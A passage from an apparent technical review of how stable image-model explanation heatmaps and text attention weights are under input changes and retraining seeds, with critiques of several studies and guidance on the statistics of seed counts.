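|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 10, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.86 |

The first version moves the brightest spot, but its rank correlation stays high. The second only reorders the dim cells, which most viewers would ignore, but its rank correlation falls by more than half. A stability result should therefore include at least one measure of the whole map and one of its peak.

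Blank areas can inflate the scores. If both maps are zero throughout a window, the SSIM there is 1, so two sparse maps can score well even if their bright spots disagree. Breaking ties between zeros by position can also inflate rank correlation, because cells that are blank in both maps then get similar ranks. Giving tied cells their average rank avoids this.

As in the weight-scrambling test, the similarity between heatmaps of different images provides a baseline. Suppose attention maps have a similarity of 0.90 for two versions of one image and 0.85 for unrelated images, while Grad-CAM heatmaps have 0.80 and 0.30. Grad-CAM is more stable relative to its baseline, even though its raw similarity is lower. It covers 71% of the distance from its baseline to 1 (0.50 out of 0.70), while attention covers a third (0.05 out of 0.15).

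### Leaving out images whose prediction changed

If a small change to an X-ray switches the network's prediction from "pneumonia" to "normal", the heatmap should change too. Counting that change as instability would mark down the explanation method for reflecting the new prediction.

Including images whose predictions change also distorts comparisons between networks. In a hypothetical test on two networks, an explainer's heatmaps have a similarity of 0.9 when the prediction stays the same and 0.3 when it changes. The first network keeps its prediction for 60 of 100 images and the second for 90. The average over all images is 0.66 for the first network and 0.84 for the second, although the explainer behaves identically on both. Excluding the images whose predictions change gives 0.9 for each.

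Requiring only that the top class stay the same is a weak condition, because its probability can still fall from 0.95 to 0.40. A limit on the change in class score excludes such cases. A comparison of two networks should use only the images on which both keep their predictions, and should include the share of images that remain alongside the result. If only a few remain, they are probably the easiest ones.

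### The 2026 stability suite

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compared explanations only when the prediction stayed the same after an image was altered. They altered about 70,000 images from three datasets in five ways: rotating them by 15 degrees, shifting them sideways by 20 pixels, increasing their brightness by 50%, adding random noise, and applying strong JPEG compression. Four pre-trained networks classified the images, and four post-hoc methods explained the predictions. These methods included GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients and averages gradients at randomly sampled points.

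The composite score is the mean of SSIM, the overlap of the top 100 values, and the rank correlation $\rho$ rescaled to $(\rho+1)/2$. The first three numeric columns below are for ImageNet.

| Explainer | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
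| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM came first on every dataset with every network, and the four methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. The rank correlations in the table are lower than the published ones. For example, the paper reports 0.60 for Integrated Gradients, but its composite scores add up only if that figure has already been rescaled, in which case the actual correlation is 0.21. The order of the pixels therefore changed much more than the paper suggests when it calls the order moderately stable.

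Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains much of its lead. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the 7 by 7 grid smooths out small disturbances, as blurring would. Averaging the Integrated Gradients maps down to the same grid would show how much of the lead remains. Grad-CAM's low top-100 overlap could result from only a small shift in the map. If its single map fills all three colour channels, the top 100 values cover about 33 pixels, roughly a 6 by 6 square. Moving such a square by three pixels cuts the overlap to 0.33.

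When the suite rotates or shifts an image, it compares the new heatmap with the original heatmap without rotating or shifting the original to match. A heatmap that follows the object perfectly therefore loses points, which makes it hard to interpret the suite's finding that rotation disturbs heatmaps more than noise does. Rotating the original heatmap before the comparison, as in the test for flips and crops described earlier, would correct this problem.

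LIME and RISE also sample their masks at random, so each can give two different heatmaps for the same image and network. Running either method twice on the unaltered image shows how much of its instability comes from sampling. Attention maps and Grad-CAM don't have this variation.

The suite's figures also conflict with each other. It reports that predictions survived 63.3% of the alterations on ImageNet, but if we take the highest survival rate it gives for each of the five alterations, on any network and dataset, those rates average 40.8%. The text gives 0.790 as the lowest Grad-CAM composite score for any network on ImageNet, yet the average over the four networks is 0.722. On COCO, the networks had new final layers that apparently received no training, so those heatmaps explain arbitrary outputs. The ranking of the methods is more believable than any single number, but none of the methods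 is a built-in attention map.

### Heatmaps from retrained networks

In one of the earlier seed studies, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained a DenseNet-121 to detect excess fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They kept the network's design and the split of the data fixed, and changed the random seed or the order of the training images. Accuracy stayed at about 75%. For each pair of networks, they then trained a simple classifier to tell which network a heatmap came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the heatmaps is

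$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,|M-0.5| .$$

The consistency was 0.33 for SHAP, a method that credits each feature with its average effect over many combinations of the others, and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. This means the simple classifier recognised the network about 83% of the time with SHAP and 92% with Integrated Gradients. Watson and colleagues chose this measure for its sensitivity to small differences, but it may be too sensitive for judging what a user would see. If two networks gave identical heatmaps except that one always had a slightly brighter pixel in the corner, the classifier could separate them perfectly and the consistency would be zero.

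Arun and others also studied chest X-rays in 2021. According to Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's summary, gradient-based heatmaps varied substantially when the networks were retrained, and several methods located disease no better than chance. Elangovan and Ting (2026) report in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that XRAI, the most repeatable method on one network, did not do equally well on another.

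*Instability and Interpretability Discrepancies Between CNNs and Vision Transformers in Keratoconus Detection* (2026) found that, of the two architectures it compared, the one with more stable explanations across training seeds had less faithful explanations. Keratoconus is a disease in which the cornea bulges into a cone. The study trained a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer on 4,011 maps of the cornea's shape, with seven seeds each, and explained both with Grad-CAM.

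The average SSIM between heatmaps from different seeds was 0.456 for the convolutional network and 0.604 for the transformer. But removing the highlighted pixels lowered the convolutional network's confidence more, which suggests that its less stable heatmaps marked regions that had more influence on its predictions. The study describes this as a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. Two architectures are too few to establish a trade-off, and the larger drop could also mean that the convolutional network is more sensitive to missing pixels in general. Removing random regions of the same size from both networks' input images would distinguish these explanations.

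Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found much higher stability, but they retrained much less of each network. Their networks predict how real AI-generated images look to people. They froze six pre-trained networks and trained only a small set of final layers, ten times for each network, so the feature maps were identical in all ten runs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layers, the split of the images, and a step that removed unhelpful channels before computing the heatmaps.

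The table gives the average correlation between the heatmaps from different runs, and the overlap of their brightest 5%. For LIME, the overlap is between its most positive image segments. Barlow Twins is a ResNet trained without labels.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
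| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

In this set-up, Grad-CAM sums the same feature maps in every run and only their weights differ, so correlations of 0.99 are weak evidence about networks trained from scratch. Even in this set-up, similar predictions do not guarantee similar heatmaps. DenseNet161's predictions correlated at 0.90 between runs, about as well as ResNet152's, but the overlap of its Grad-CAM maps was only 0.41.

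The two VGG networks had some of the most stable Grad-CAM maps, but they had not learned to judge authenticity itself. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the human ratings of authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for image quality. Heatmaps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly. With a method that covers small patches of pixels, there was almost no agreement except between the two VGG networks.

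Summaries over many images may be more stable than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into a 16 by 16 grid, gives each region a score from Grad-CAM and correlates the regional scores of different models. These correlations remained stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Looking for a general bias in a network may therefore require fewer seeds than relying on one patient's heatmap.

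### Attention weights across seeds

Most of the evidence on built-in attention comes from text. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained text classifiers with ten random seeds each, keeping the data, design and settings fixed. They compared attention weights, gradients and LIME explanations on the same sentences, and repeated part of the work with 100 seeds in an appendix.

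Between 40% and 60% of the most important words differed from seed to seed. The selections still agreed far more than chance would predict, since two random selections of a fifth of the words would have an overlap of only about 0.11. But the differences are large enough to change how a reader would interpret the highlighted words. In one example, two networks gave the same correct answer with high confidence while attending to completely different words. *SEAT* (2022) also found that ordinary attention in text models was unstable across seeds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had retrained their networks to measure the same variation.

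In Madhyastha and Jain's experiments, gradients and LIME varied in a similar way to attention. This suggests that the attention mechanism was not the only cause of the variation, and that the networks themselves had learned to use different words. Averaging each network's weights during training made the networks more alike, and in one case reduced the divergence between their attention maps by about 60%.

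Searches have found no comparable test for attention modules such as CBAM in image networks, so it is unknown whether their maps are more or less stable across seeds than Grad-CAM's.

The nearest evidence comes from pathology slides. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention weights of individual slides during training, using four attention-pooling methods and two datasets. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between successive attention maps and found that the weights kept oscillating from one epoch to the next. To stabilise them, they added a second copy of the attention module, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and penalised the first when its attention differed from the copy's.

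Because of these oscillations, stopping training a few epochs earlier could yield a different heatmap. They occur within a single training run, however, so they do not measure seed stability. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) reports that the classification performance of such networks also differs greatly between runs. A seed test on slides should therefore fix the stopping rule and report accuracy for every run.

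The missing test on CBAM could use existing methods. Researchers would train the attention network with several seeds, take the spatial attention map and a Grad-CAM map at the same layer of each network, and compare each kind of map across seeds on images that all the networks classify alike. The baseline would be the similarity between maps of different images. Channel weights, such as those of squeeze-and-excitation, can't be compared this way when the networks are trained from scratch, because channel 17 in one network has no particular relation to channel 17 in another.

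### A ranking that changed with the explainer

Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explainer. Their evidence comes from three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer of each network for ten epochs, then the whole network for ten more. They compared the heatmaps after epochs 8 and 19 on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

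This test measures how much a heatmap changes when fine-tuning alters the network's weights. It uses the same image and no second seed, so it measures neither input stability nor seed stability. A faithful heatmap should change if fine-tuning changes what the network relies on.

The overlap below is the IoU of the areas where each map exceeds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation compares the full maps.

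| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Judged by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks trade places, and ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal.

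Even this exchange depends on how the classes are weighted in the average. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but has 53% of the weight, and it accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM. Without the weights, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which is negligible on the paper's own effect-size scale.

The choice of similarity measure has a larger effect than the choice of explainer. With either explainer, ranking the networks by correlation reverses the order given by overlap. A low threshold may be part of the reason. Two unrelated masks that each cover 90% of the image have an expected overlap of about 0.82, so broad maps can appear stable however much the values inside them change.

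Elangovan and Ting report p-values below 0.001 for all their comparisons. Their tests use the 2,430 images as the sample, and they report no repeat training runs. The tests therefore show that these particular trained networks differ, but not that the three designs would differ again after retraining.

### How many seeds a difference needs

The same problem arises for every score in a comparison of explainers, including deletion scores. If the question is about a type of network, each trained network is one observation, however many images it classifies. For $n$ seeds with a mean score $\bar x$ and a standard deviation $s$ between seeds, the 95% interval is

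$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is large when there are few seeds. The wafer-map study used three seeds and 594 images per network, which makes a convenient example. With three seeds, $t_2$ is 4.30, so a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an interval of ±4.30 × 0.02/√3, or about ±0.05.

Pooling the images as if they were independent gives a much narrower interval. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval is ±1.96 × 0.25/√594, or about ±0.02. With a hundred times as many images, it would shrink to about ±0.002, even though there would still be only three trained networks.

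Each added seed narrows the interval by less than the one before. With the same standard deviation of 0.02, the interval is ±0.025 for five seeds, ±0.018 for seven and ±0.014 for ten.

Planning a comparison requires a slightly different calculation, because both sets of scores vary. The next table gives the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the first case, the scores come from two separately trained sets of networks, such as plain networks and attention networks, both explained with Grad-CAM. In the second, two explainers run on the same trained networks, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across seeds. Each set of scores again has a standard deviation of 0.02.

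| True difference | Two sets of networks: seeds for each | Two explainers on the same networks: seeds in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 17 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3 |

Testing both explainers on the same networks makes the comparison more precise, because a seed that raises one explainer's score tends to raise the other's, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared variation. The analysis must then use the difference for each network rather than two separate averages. If the two scores were uncorrelated, this advantage would mostly disappear.

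The required number of seeds grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.02 raises it from 17 to 64. Three pilot runs are too few to tell which value is right. If they give a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.01 to 0.13. It is safer to plan for a larger standard deviation than the pilot suggests.

Seed stability itself needs one more precaution, because it compares networks in pairs. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network belongs to nine of them, so a single unusual run lowers nine similarities at once. Treating the 45 values as independent again makes the interval too narrow. One remedy is the jackknife, which leaves out one network at a time and recalculates the average similarity $\theta_i$ of the rest. With $\bar\theta$ for the mean of these averages, the standard error is

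$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}.$$

A simpler but less efficient option is to use each network in only one pair. Ten seeds then give five independent pairs, and the seven seeds of the keratoconus study would give three.
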